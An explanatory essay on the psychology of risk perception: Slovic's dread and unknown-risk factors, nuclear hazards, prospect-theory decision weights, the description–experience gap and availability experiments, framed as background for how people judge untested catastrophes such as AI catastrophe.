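# Dread, availability and the description–experience gap: how people judge catastrophes they have not lived through

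## Terms and background: risk, dread, description and experience

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge dangers and why their judgments often differ from the statistics of death and injury. *Rating the Risks* (1979), by the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, reports a 1970s survey in which three groups of lay people and one group of experts ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Two of the lay groups, college students and members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The experts ranked it twentieth, below swimming and bicycles, according to the full ranking reprinted in Slovic and Weber's *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events* (2002).

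Hardly anyone in the lay groups can have lived through a nuclear accident, so they knew about nuclear danger from other people's accounts. The same is true of nuclear war. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Nearly everyone except the survivors of those bombings knows what such a bomb does only from photographs, films and testimony.

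An AI catastrophe is harm from AI systems on a scale that kills very many people or ends human control of the future, up to extinction. None has happened, so people have no experience of one and can go only on arguments, scenarios and probability estimates. Whether people take dangers of this sort too seriously or not seriously enough depends partly on how they learned of them and partly on what "seriously" means.

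### Hazards, probabilities and expected deaths

The word "risk" causes confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five technical senses. The word can mean an unwanted event, as when lung cancer is called a risk for smokers, or the cause of the event, as when smoking is called a risk. It can also mean a probability, as in the statement that the risk of disease shortening a smoker's life is about 50%. In many technical fields, the standard meaning is probability multiplied by severity, while decision theorists use the word for a choice made with known probabilities. Slovic and Weber remark that an expert may use the word several times in one paragraph and mean something different each time.

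A hazard is a thing or activity that can cause harm, such as a cigarette, a wet staircase or a reactor. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely an event is. Expected deaths are the probability of an accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If a ferry has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of sinking and killing all 200 people aboard, its expected deaths are 0.2 a year, although nobody dies in almost every year and 200 people die in a year when it sinks.

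According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the use of "risk" for this product entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American assessment of nuclear power. The study put the worst credible reactor accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, and its chance in a given year, with 100 reactors running, at about 1 in 2,000,000. The product is roughly 0.0017 deaths a year, or one death every 600 years. This figure covers a single type of accident and leaves out later deaths. Someone who means expected deaths by "risk" will find the risk negligible, while someone thinking about 3,300 people dying in one accident may not, even if they agree on the facts.

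Counting deaths also involves choices. For a chemical plant, Slovic and Weber list deaths per million people, deaths per facility, deaths per ton of product and loss of life expectancy, among other measures. Loss of life expectancy gives more weight to the death of a young person than to that of an old one, while a plain count gives every death equal weight, whether or not the person chose the danger. Picking a measure takes a value judgment, but how many people the plant kills does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. Slovic and Weber therefore go too far when they conclude, from these choices and the amount of judgment in any risk model, that there is no such thing as "real risk". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is unsure whether a grass snake is poisonous, yet she runs no risk of poisoning because the species has no poison.

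Perceived risk is how risky people say a hazard is, not an estimate of the deaths it causes. The usual phrase "risk perception" is a little misleading, since people do not perceive the risk of a nuclear war the way they perceive heat. The surveys measure something closer to attitude and expectation.

It is also hard to call a perceived risk mistaken when the actual probability is unknown. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a familiar component from a long record of its use. For a new type of component they have to rely on expert judgment, and the estimate is much less reliable. Decision theorists describe decisions as "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are unavailable or only partly available. Decisions about nuclear war and AI catastrophe are made under uncertainty, so a claim that the public exaggerates or neglects either danger always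 compares public perception with somebody's estimate.

### Heuristics, biases, and two ways of learning

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that quickly answers a hard question by answering an easier one. For example, many people's first thought is that a whale is a fish because it looks like one. Slovic and Weber use this example to contrast a fast process that relies on similarity, association and feeling with a slow one that applies rules (whales are warm-blooded, so they are not fish). Judging by resemblance works for herring and cod, but it makes the same mistake with whales and dolphins. A bias is an error that consistently goes in one direction, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilos too heavy every morning. A scale that sometimes reads too high and sometimes too low is unreliable but not biased. The shortcut that matters most for rare disasters is the availability heuristic, which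 is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

People can learn about a rare event by reading or hearing what can happen and how often, or by experiencing the outcomes one at a time. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the difference with the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. According to the paper, parents who look up the vaccine on the website of the American immunisation programme read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Doctors can read the same figures, but they also have their own patients to go by, and few doctors have seen such a reaction.

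If 1 in 14,000 vaccinated children has a seizure afterwards, a doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has about a 93% chance of never having seen one. She and parents who worry about seizures may therefore disagree about the vaccine even though they have access to the same statistics. This example is an illustration, since Hertwig and colleagues studied students, not doctors or parents, and used small sums of money.

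People make a decision from description when they are told the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and a decision from experience when they learn the outcomes by encountering them. The description–experience gap is the systematic difference between these two kinds of choice in otherwise identical problems. In the early experiments, people's choices gave rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they sampled them.

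### Expected value and decision weights

"Too much" and "too little" need a standard. The oldest one goes back to the letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged about gambling in the mid-1600s. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

A gamble with an 80% chance of $4 and a 20% chance of nothing has an expected value of 0.8 × $4 = $3.20. That is more than a guaranteed $3, so a person who maximises expected value takes the gamble.

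People do not generally choose by expected value, and in some cases it would be odd if they did. In the St. Petersburg paradox, a coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every extra flip. The expected value is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, and because every term equals 1, the sum is infinite. Yet people will pay only a modest sum to play. The eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli explained this by arguing that extra money is less useful the more a person has, so the second thousand dollars adds less than the first. Expected utility theory, which grew out of his answer, replaces each sum of money with its usefulness to the person but leaves the probabilities as they are.

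People also don't weigh outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. A change from 99% to certainty affects their choices more than a change from 10% to 11%, although both are one percentage point. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, accounts for this by multiplying the value of each outcome by a decision weight, a number that represents how much the outcome influences the choice. A person overweights an event when its decision weight is higher than its probability, which means she chooses as if the event were more likely than it is. She underweights it when the weight is lower than the probability.

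Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the weights a formula. For losses it is

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g), with g = 0.69

where p is the probability of the loss. With g = 1 the weight would equal the probability. Now take a 1% chance of a loss. The top of the fraction is 0.01^0.69, or about 0.042. The sum inside the lower bracket is 0.042 + 0.993 = 1.035, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives about 1.051. The weight is 0.042 / 1.051, or about 0.04. A 1% chance of loss therefore counts in the choice about as much as a 4% chance would if people took probabilities at face value. The same formula turns 10% into about 17%, 50% into 45% and 90% into 77%, so the overweighting is confined to the low end. For gains the curve is slightly more bent, with an exponent of 0.61.

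These numbers, which have come to stand for human choice in general, come from 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford who attended three one-hour sessions and received a flat $25. On each trial, a computer displayed a gamble and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list then narrowed down the amount at which the student switched. The students didn't win or lose anything by their choices, though Tversky and Kahneman argue that payment made little difference in experiments of this kind. For unlikely losses, 22 of the 25 mostly preferred to accept a sure loss, and three mostly preferred to gamble.

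The 4% is also a smoothed figure. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to a sure loss of $3, when the expected loss is $2. With $400 at stake, the sure loss rose to $14, against an expected loss of $4, so overweighting of the same probability went from mild to strong. Tversky and Kahneman call the formula a reasonably good approximation only between 5% and 95%, and even the 1% example lies outside that range. For a probability of one in a million, the formula gives a weight about 72 times the probability, which the experiment did not test. They warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them.

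### Belief, fear and action

Researchers infer a decision weight from people's choices, not from the beliefs they state. Suppose a woman pays $14 a year to insure a $400 phone against theft, and the chance of theft is 1%. She chooses as if the chance were at least 3.5%, but if asked how likely theft is, she may sincerely answer 1%. Perhaps she buys the insurance because she hates the thought of losing the phone, or wants to stop thinking about it.

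How likely people say an event is, how much they fear it and what they do about it are separate quantities, so a study that measures one has not measured the others. A nervous flyer may know that airliners almost never crash, yet dread every take-off and still fly twice a month.

Ratings of perceived risk reflect both what people believe about a hazard and how much they fear it. Slovic and Weber report that when lay people estimate the annual deaths from a hazard, their answers are somewhat similar to the technical estimates, but their ratings of risk are more closely related to other qualities, such as the potential for catastrophe or a threat to future generations. They also cite Holtgrave and Weber (1993), who found that a model combining dread with outcomes and probabilities best predicted perceived risk, for both financial and health risks. A high risk rating for nuclear power is therefore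 poor evidence that the rater has the number of deaths wrong.

Fear and action are loosely linked. In Slovic and Weber's account, fear serves as a reminder of a danger until the person does something about it, but almost any action may be enough to end the fear. Weber had earlier coined the term "single action bias" for people's tendency to take one protective step and then stop, even where several would help. She saw this pattern in settings as different as medical diagnosis and farmers' responses to climate change. Slovic and Weber suggest, as an interpretation, that people stop because the first step relieves their fear. Fear can also prompt a step that makes things worse. Their example is a person who buys a handgun out of fear of terrorists, although a gun fired in the home is far more likely to harm its owner, a friend or a relative than a hostile intruder.

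### Kinds of evidence

Much of what psychologists know about dread comes from rating surveys. In the survey of 30 hazards, participants gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others relative to it, so a hazard rated 200 was judged twenty times as risky. They also rated each hazard on qualities such as how voluntary, familiar or deadly it was. This method, called the psychometric paradigm, looks for a few dimensions that underlie many such ratings. The main one is dread risk, on which hazards score high if they seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, unfairly distributed and frightening. These surveys are good for finding which qualities go together with high perceived risk. They are weak evidence of cause, since people may call a technology dreadful because they already think it risky. They also don't measure behaviour.

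Laboratory experiments are better at showing cause. Hertwig and colleagues gave the same gambles to two groups of 50 students. One group read the odds, while the other learned about them by clicking buttons and seeing the outcomes. If the groups choose differently, the way they learned the odds is the obvious explanation. But laboratory experiments don't reproduce the scale of a catastrophe. In this one, a point was worth two cents, and a "rare" event was anything with a probability of 20% or less, a cut-off the researchers themselves call somewhat arbitrary. The rarest outcome had a probability of 2.5%. Applying the result to a war that might kill millions, at odds nobody knows, requires an argument beyond the experiment itself.

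People deciding whether to buy insurance after a flood, or to stop flying after a hijacking, have their own money and safety at stake, unlike participants in laboratory studies. But a disaster brings news coverage, new rules and new prices at the same time, so it is hard to tell what people are responding to. Purchase records and passenger counts also do not show whether people changed their estimate of the danger or only felt it more strongly.

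Opinion polls are the only source here that can represent a whole country's views, provided the sample is sound. A pollster can ask how likely people think a nuclear war is, or how worried they are about AI, and repeat the question for years. But respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, and their answers can shift with the wording, especially on subjects they have never had to think about. There is no aftermath of an AI catastrophe to study, so most of the evidence on that risk has to come from polls and experiments with written messages.

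## Rating surveys: what makes a hazard dreaded

The psychometric paradigm began with a question about regulation, "How safe is safe enough?", which the American engineer Chauncey Starr asked in 1969. He assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance between risk and benefit through trial and error, so accident statistics would show how much risk people accept. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report his two main conclusions in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. The first is that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity that brings twice the benefit may carry eight times the risk. The second is that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, as from an involuntary hazard with the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

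Starr's method assumes that people accept the risks they live with, although they may not know about them or have any say in them. His distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks also fits some cases badly. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, gives the example of a car ferry. Starr's scheme classes a ferry trip as involuntary and sailing one's own boat as voluntary, yet nobody forces the passengers aboard. The two trips differ in other ways, such as whether the person at risk is steering.

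In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people directly about 30 activities and technologies, ranging from home appliances to nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses. Some rated the risks and others the benefits. Everyone then said how much safer each activity would have to be for its risk to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who later repeated the survey, report in *What makes risk acceptable* (2016) that half of the original answers called for more safety and only 40% accepted the present risk. Starr's assumption was therefore wrong, at least for these people.

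Finally, the participants rated every hazard on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether the risk is voluntary, whether death comes immediately or later, whether the people exposed know the risk, whether scientists know it, and whether a person can avoid harm by skill or care. They also covered whether the risk is new or old, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how likely it is to be fatal if something goes wrong, and whether people can think about it fairly calmly or dread it at gut level.

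### Nine scales and two dimensions

Many of these scales overlap. Hazards that people rate as voluntary, for example, also tend to get high ratings for being controllable and well known. Factor analysis replaces such overlapping scales with a few dimensions, in four steps:

1. Average everyone's answers, so that each of the 30 hazards has nine numbers, one per scale.
2. Correlate every pair of scales across the 30 hazards. A correlation is close to 1 if hazards that are high on one scale are also high on the other, close to 0 if the scales are unrelated, and close to −1 if they run in opposite directions.
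3. Find the weighted sum of the nine scales that captures as much as possible of the differences between hazards. This is the first factor. Then find another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left.
4. See which scales correlate strongly with each factor, and name the factor after them. These correlations are the factor's loadings.

Researchers choose the names of the factors. In the 1978 data, the first factor accounted for 59% of the variation in the average ratings, and hazards scored high on it if people considered them involuntary, delayed, new and poorly known. The second accounted for 21% and depended mostly on how likely a mishap was to be fatal (a loading of 0.91). The scale for gut-level dread loaded slightly more on the first factor (0.67) than on the second (0.60). Fischhoff and colleagues called the factors "technological risk"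 and "severity", and the names "unknown risk" and "dread risk" became usual only in later studies.

Those studies used longer lists. The best-known map, in Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), places 81 hazards by their ratings on 18 characteristics. Hazards score high on dread risk if people rate them as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, unfair and frightening, and also as involuntary, hard to reduce, increasing and dangerous to future generations. They score high on unknown risk if people rate them as new, unobservable, delayed in their effects, and unknown to science and to those exposed. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

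"Dread" therefore refers to both a single question about gut feeling and a dimension that includes severity, control and fairness. A high score on the dimension does not show that people fear the hazard, since they may only judge it to be severe.

### Where nuclear hazards fall

On the map of 81 hazards, nuclear weapons and nuclear power score highest on dread risk, but reactor accidents score high on unknown risk while nuclear war scores low. The low score means that participants thought the effects of nuclear war were visible, quick and well understood. A hazard can be familiar in this sense even to people who know it only from accounts.

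League members and students ranked nuclear power first, but the third lay group, a business and professional association called the Active Club, ranked it eighth and put handguns first. The experts ranked motor vehicles, smoking and alcohol highest. The lay groups also disagreed about other hazards. For example, students ranked pesticides fourth, while the Active Club ranked them fifteenth. "The public" in this research is an average of groups that sometimes differ from one another about as much as they differ from the experts.

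All the groups nevertheless described nuclear power in much the same way. *Rating the Risks* reports that nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of nearly every scale: involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, did not score this way, and neither did electricity from other sources. So neither radiation nor power generation alone explains the ratings.

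Dread risk was also the best predictor of what people wanted done. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier lay people judged it, the more they wanted the risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. The experts' risk ratings were only weakly related to either dimension.

### Ordinary years and disastrous years

Lay people's risk ratings reflect more than the number of deaths they expect in an average year. The experts' ratings followed technical estimates of annual deaths, which the researchers found for 25 of the 30 hazards, so closely that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths. The lay ratings correlated only moderately with these estimates.

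Lay people's expectations for a disastrous year explained more. Participants estimated the deaths in an average year, then said how many times higher the toll would be in a disastrous one. For nuclear power, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. A toll of 100,000 is thirty times the prompt deaths in the Reactor Safety Study's worst credible accident, though participants may also have counted later deaths.

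*Rating the Risks* concludes that the potential for disaster explains much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll. It doesn't explain the gap for most of the other hazards, such as bicycles and food colouring, because nobody expects them to kill tens of thousands of people in a single year. When the researchers combined both kinds of death estimate with the ratings of dread and lethality, they could predict the average risk ratings of League members and students almost perfectly.

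### Accidents as signals: Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Nobody died at the time, and Slovic and colleagues report that experts expected few if any later cancers. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) write in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that the accident nevertheless devastated the utility company, led to stricter rules, reduced the operation of reactors around the world and strengthened public opposition to nuclear power.

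Analysts of the time calculated the social cost of an accident that kills N people as N raised to some power a. If a is greater than 1, one large accident counts for more than many small ones with the same total deaths. If a is 1.5, for example, an accident that kills 100 people has a social cost of 1,000, while 100 accidents that kill one person each have a combined cost of 100. The formula gives Three Mile Island a social cost of zero because the accident killed no one.

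Slovic and colleagues suggest that people's reactions to an accident also depend on what it reveals. They asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. Five were routine misfortunes, and five were informative because they showed that something was wrong with a technology. In one routine accident, a bus skidded on ice and 27 people died, while in one informative accident, the steering failed in a new model of car and three people died. The women's ratings of suffering and grief rose with the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worried they would be, how many people should hear of the accident and how much effort should go into preventing another one depended on how informative the accident was, and the death toll did not affect these ratings.

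A larger study measured signal potential, which is how far people take an accident as a warning that similar or worse ones may follow. For each of 30 hazards, 78 students rated how strong a warning an accident with one or two deaths would be. Signal potential correlated 0.58 with dread risk, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. It also correlated 0.94 with the students' ratings of how serious such an accident would be. Since the same students gave both ratings, part of that last correlation may reflect a general impression of each hazard.

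It is often reasonable to treat an accident as a signal of future risk. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that serious reactor accidents happen once in 20,000 reactor-years, and gives a 10% chance to a much worse rate of once in 1,000. Then one accident happens in the first 500 reactor-years, such as 50 reactors running for ten years. This is about twelve times as likely under the worse rate, so she should now give that rate a chance of about 58%. These figures are invented, but for any technology with a short record, even an accident that kills nobody can be strong evidence about the risk of deadly ones.

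The utility's losses and the stricter rules after Three Mile Island came from decisions by regulators, investors and companies as well as from public fear, so the accident doesn't show that the public reasoned this way. Kasperson and colleagues call the whole process social amplification, in which scientists, agencies, news media, activist groups and friends each strengthen or weaken the information they pass on. The process can also leave well-documented dangers with too little attention, and their examples include indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt.

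### Repeating the survey in 2013 and 2025

In August 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber gave the same 30 hazards and nine scales to 83 Americans whom they recruited online for $3 each. They dropped eight people who had not read the instructions, which left 75, of whom only 33 rated perceived risk and 42 rated benefits. The order of the hazards had changed little in 35 years, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the old and new risk ratings. Handguns now ranked first and nuclear power second.

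Two factors again accounted for most of the variation in the scales. The table gives the loadings, with each scale named for its high end.

| Scale | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
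| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Dread risk accounted for 37% of the variation in 2013, up from 21%, and now included control and voluntariness. Nuclear power, an outlier on both dimensions in 1978, had dropped to tenth on unknown risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that people have become more used to nuclear power, but they caution that both samples are too small for a proper comparison.

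At least part of the drop probably comes from how the scores were calculated. In 2013 the scale for fatal consequences had a loading of −0.70 on unknown risk, so a hazard scored lower on that dimension just for being rated deadly. Participants rated nuclear power the deadliest of the 30 hazards, and still the newest. When the loadings are plotted on a plane, all nine move in the same direction around the centre between 1978 and 2013, which suggests that the axes rotated as well as opinions changing. The same problem affects another 2013 result, that perceived risk was higher for better-known hazards.

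In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in risk for the hazards they considered riskier, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. This finding did not replicate in 2013, when the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too small to distinguish from chance. But some of the 2013 figures are hard to believe. Participants who had rated risk apparently wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but were content with the present risk from handguns, which they had just rated the riskiest item on the list. There may be a mistake in the data, so it would be unwise to conclude that the link has disappeared.

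Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, used a larger sample of 382 people and a list of 24 activities, nine of them new, including global warming and fake news. The two dimensions appeared again in the averages, but individual ratings supported them only modestly. The individual ratings also showed a very strong tendency for people who saw more benefit in an activity to see less risk in it. The surveys of 1978 and 2013 could not have shown this pattern, because each participant rated only the risks or only the benefits.

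### What the averages hide

Nearly all of these studies analyse the average ratings for each hazard rather than individual people's ratings. To see how much this matters, Slovic and colleagues reanalysed the ratings of 95 lay people. Across the 30 hazards, average dread and average perceived risk correlated at 0.68. They then checked, for each hazard, whether the people who dreaded it more also considered it riskier. The mean correlation was 0.19. For nuclear power it was 0.24, so differences in dread accounted for about 6% of the variation in perceived risk.

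This is Sjöberg's main, long-standing objection to the psychometric model. He estimates that the model explains about 20% of the variation in individual ratings, while its supporters claim 60% or more based on averages. He calls the higher figure a "statistical illusion" in *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*.

A simple example shows how averaging produces such a difference. In it, 76 people share exactly the same view of how bad each hazard is, and each rating of dread or risk combines that view with an equally large random quirk. For any one person, dread then explains 25% of the variation in risk ratings across hazards. Averaging the ratings of all 76 people nearly cancels out the quirks and raises this figure to 97%. But among people rating a single hazard, dread explains none of the variation in risk ratings, because only the quirks differ.

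Sjöberg is therefore right that we can learn little about individuals from a good fit to averages. But a figure of 20% doesn't refute the model, because even a perfect relation between dread and risk yields only 25% in the imaginary case. Averages are suitable for explaining why people in general consider nuclear power riskier than bicycles, but not why one neighbour fears a reactor and another does not.

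A varied sample helps in testing whether dread explains why individuals judge risks differently. If everyone in a group dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain any differences within the group. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Gardner and others of 367 people, including environmentalists, car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers, in which many of the relations found in group averages also appeared across individuals. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) also concludes that the classic factors explain more about individual participants than researchers had thought.

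Sjöberg raises two other objections that the averaging argument doesn't answer. He thinks dread is probably a consequence of perceived risk, not a cause, and correlations can't show which it is. He also claims that the researchers left out an important factor, the sense that a technology tampers with nature, and that this accounts for some of what they attribute to dread. In a later paper he adds that repeating the same questionnaire many times can't show that it is valid, and that novelty has little influence on perceived risk.

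His own alternative has a weakness too, because its predictors are very close to perceived risk itself. He used people's attitude to the technology, their general sensitivity to risk and their rating of a specific risk to explain well over 60% of the variation in the perceived risk of nuclear waste, so the high figure is no surprise. Some of his other findings are disputed. He reported that demands for risk reduction depend on the severity of the harm and not on perceived risk. *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all* replies that a large literature contradicts him and that his research designs are at fault.

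The results also depend on which hazards and questions the researchers choose. Slovic and colleagues report that when people judged the overall similarity of hazards without any scales, they put homicide close to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the scales were very different from theirs. In another study, people who described industrial hazards in their own words never mentioned future generations, a concern that had looked important when people rated it on a scale. Slovic and colleagues conclude that there is no universal map of risk perception. Neither the 1978 survey nor the map of 81 hazards included AI, so its position has to come from newer surveys.

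### Is dread an error?

Slovic argues in *Perception of risk* that public attitudes contain "wisdom as well as error". Lay people may lack facts, but they care about things a death count leaves out, such as whether the victims agreed to the danger and whether it threatens later generations. They may also be more aware than experts of how inconclusive the science is.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same research. He holds that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law will follow the statistical evidence, not ordinary people's judgments. The case for regulating by expected deaths is strong where money is limited. If a government makes reactors slightly safer because people dread them, when the same money would have prevented more deaths on the roads, more people die as a result.

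The survey instructions give the critics some support. Fox-Glassman and Weber, following the 1978 wording, told participants to consider the risk of dying from each activity. Anyone who gave a high rating because a danger was unfair or involuntary was answering a different question. But the instructions did not specify an average year, so participants could validly base their ratings on a possible disaster.

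It helps to separate factual beliefs from values. Better information could correct an expectation of 100,000 deaths from a reactor accident if it is wrong, but no accident statistics could refute a preference for protecting people who never agreed to a danger over people who chose it. Fischhoff, Watson and Hope, whose work Slovic and colleagues describe, proposed a way to make such preferences explicit. They scored energy technologies on deaths among the public, deaths among workers, illness, unknown risk and dread risk, then added up the weighted scores. Which technology ranked as riskiest depended on the weights. A government that regulates by expected deaths is also choosing weights, because it gives dread a weight of zero.

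Giving dread its own weight creates a problem, however. Kasperson and colleagues argue that ordinary risk analysis underestimates accidents such as Three Mile Island because it ignores their social and economic costs. Those costs are real, but many arise because people are afraid. If analysts count them as part of the risk, any fear, even one based on a false rumour, becomes partly justified by its own consequences.

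The contrast between emotional lay people and experts who count deaths is also less well supported than both sides assume. Sjöberg points out that it goes back to a very small group of professional risk assessors, who judged everything from surgery to spray cans and can't have been experts on all of it. When he and his colleagues studied specialists, nuclear experts rated the risk of nuclear power much lower than the public did but rated the risk of radon, a natural radioactive gas, about the same. Food experts gave lower ratings than the public only to risks they were responsible for. The ratings alone can't show whether specialists rate these risks lower because they know more about them or because they have reasons to think well of their own work.

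## Experiments on availability: events that come to mind easily seem more likely

Rating surveys show which hazards people consider risky, but not how people estimate risk without statistics. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often use the availability heuristic, judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, someone might judge how common divorce is in her town by thinking of divorces among people she knows. The heuristic often works because people generally find common events easier to remember or imagine than rare ones. It fails when something else, such as fame or a recent news story, makes an event easy to recall.

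In one experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 to less famous people of the other sex, such as William Fulbright. One group wrote down the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. A second group of 99 people said whether the list had contained more men or more women. Eighty of them chose the sex with the famous names, although it always had one name fewer.

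Another experiment asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters. It is easier to think of words by their first letter. Only eight consonants are more common in third place, and Tversky and Kahneman picked these five from among them. For the other consonants, judging by how easily words come to mind would generally give the right answer. The experiment shows that this shortcut can mislead people, but not how often it does.

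### The number of examples and the ease of recall

Listeners may have compared how many men's and women's names they could remember, or how easily the names came to mind. Wänke, Schwarz and Bless (1995) point out in *The Availability Heuristic Revisited* that the classic experiments don't settle which it was, because people usually recall more examples when recall is easy.

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) separated ease of recall from the number of examples recalled in *Ease of retrieval as information*. They asked some participants to recall six occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which was easy, and others to recall twelve, which was hard. The second group considered themselves less assertive, although they had recalled more examples. People who had recalled twelve *unassertive* acts even rated themselves as more assertive than people who had recalled twelve assertive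 ones. Participants apparently took the difficulty as a sign that such behaviour was not typical of them.

The effect disappeared when the researchers gave participants something else to blame for the difficulty. In one version, participants heard distracting music while they tried to remember. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) report that these participants judged themselves by the number of examples instead, and rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve than after recalling six.

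Rating one's own character is different from estimating how often something happens, so Wänke and colleagues ran a similar experiment on frequency estimates. Students gave the lowest estimates when they believed an irrelevant circumstance had helped them remember, and the highest when they believed it had hindered them. The ease-of-recall explanation predicts this, since examples that come to mind despite a hindrance must be common. But the experiment had only 28 students, divided among the conditions, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

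*Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), on the blog Replication Index, describes a project that repeated 12 experiments, including the assertiveness experiment, with a large, nationally representative sample. The assertiveness experiment was the only one that did not give the original result. It is therefore fairly clear that people overestimate how common memorable things are, but less clear that the feeling of ease is the reason. This matters for disasters that have never happened, because people have no remembered examples to count. If availability affects judgments about such disasters at all, it must work through how easily people can imagine them.

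### Forty-one causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied how people estimate real dangers. They told 40 people, recruited through the University of Oregon's campus newspaper, that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year. The participants then estimated the annual deaths from 40 other causes, from botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, to heart disease.

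The table compares some of their estimates with the official statistics. The estimates are geometric means, a type of average that limits the influence of a few enormous guesses. The researchers also fitted a curve to the estimates for all the causes, showing how estimates rose with the actual number of deaths. The fourth column gives the approximate estimate, read from this curve, for a typical cause with the same number of deaths.

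| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Typical estimate for a cause of this size | Average estimate ÷ typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 | 2.0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 380 | 1.8 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 400 | 0.3 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1,200 | 0.7 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 4,000 | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 6,300 | 0.3 |
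| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 20,000 | 0.5 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 53,000 | 0.5 |

Participants knew roughly which causes of death were more common, but their estimates were much too close together. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the average estimate for heart disease was only 68 times the average estimate for botulism. In general, people overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 800 Americans a year and underestimated those that killed more.

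This general flattening affects dull causes of death as well as vivid ones, so it is weak evidence for availability. It may arise because people start from a number they are given and don't move far enough away from it. The researchers told a second group of 34 people that electrocution killed 1,000 Americans a year, instead of giving them the motor vehicle figure. This group gave lower estimates for most causes, and their average for botulism was 88, compared with 379 in the first group. Saying that people overestimate botulism 190-fold is therefore misleading, because the error depends heavily on the number they hear first.

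Other errors are specific to certain causes. Tornadoes and lightning killed about the same number of people, but the average estimate for tornadoes was more than five times as high. Flattening can't explain this difference, because it pulls both estimates towards nearly the same value. These specific errors were very similar in the two groups, with a correlation of 0.91, although the groups had started from different numbers.

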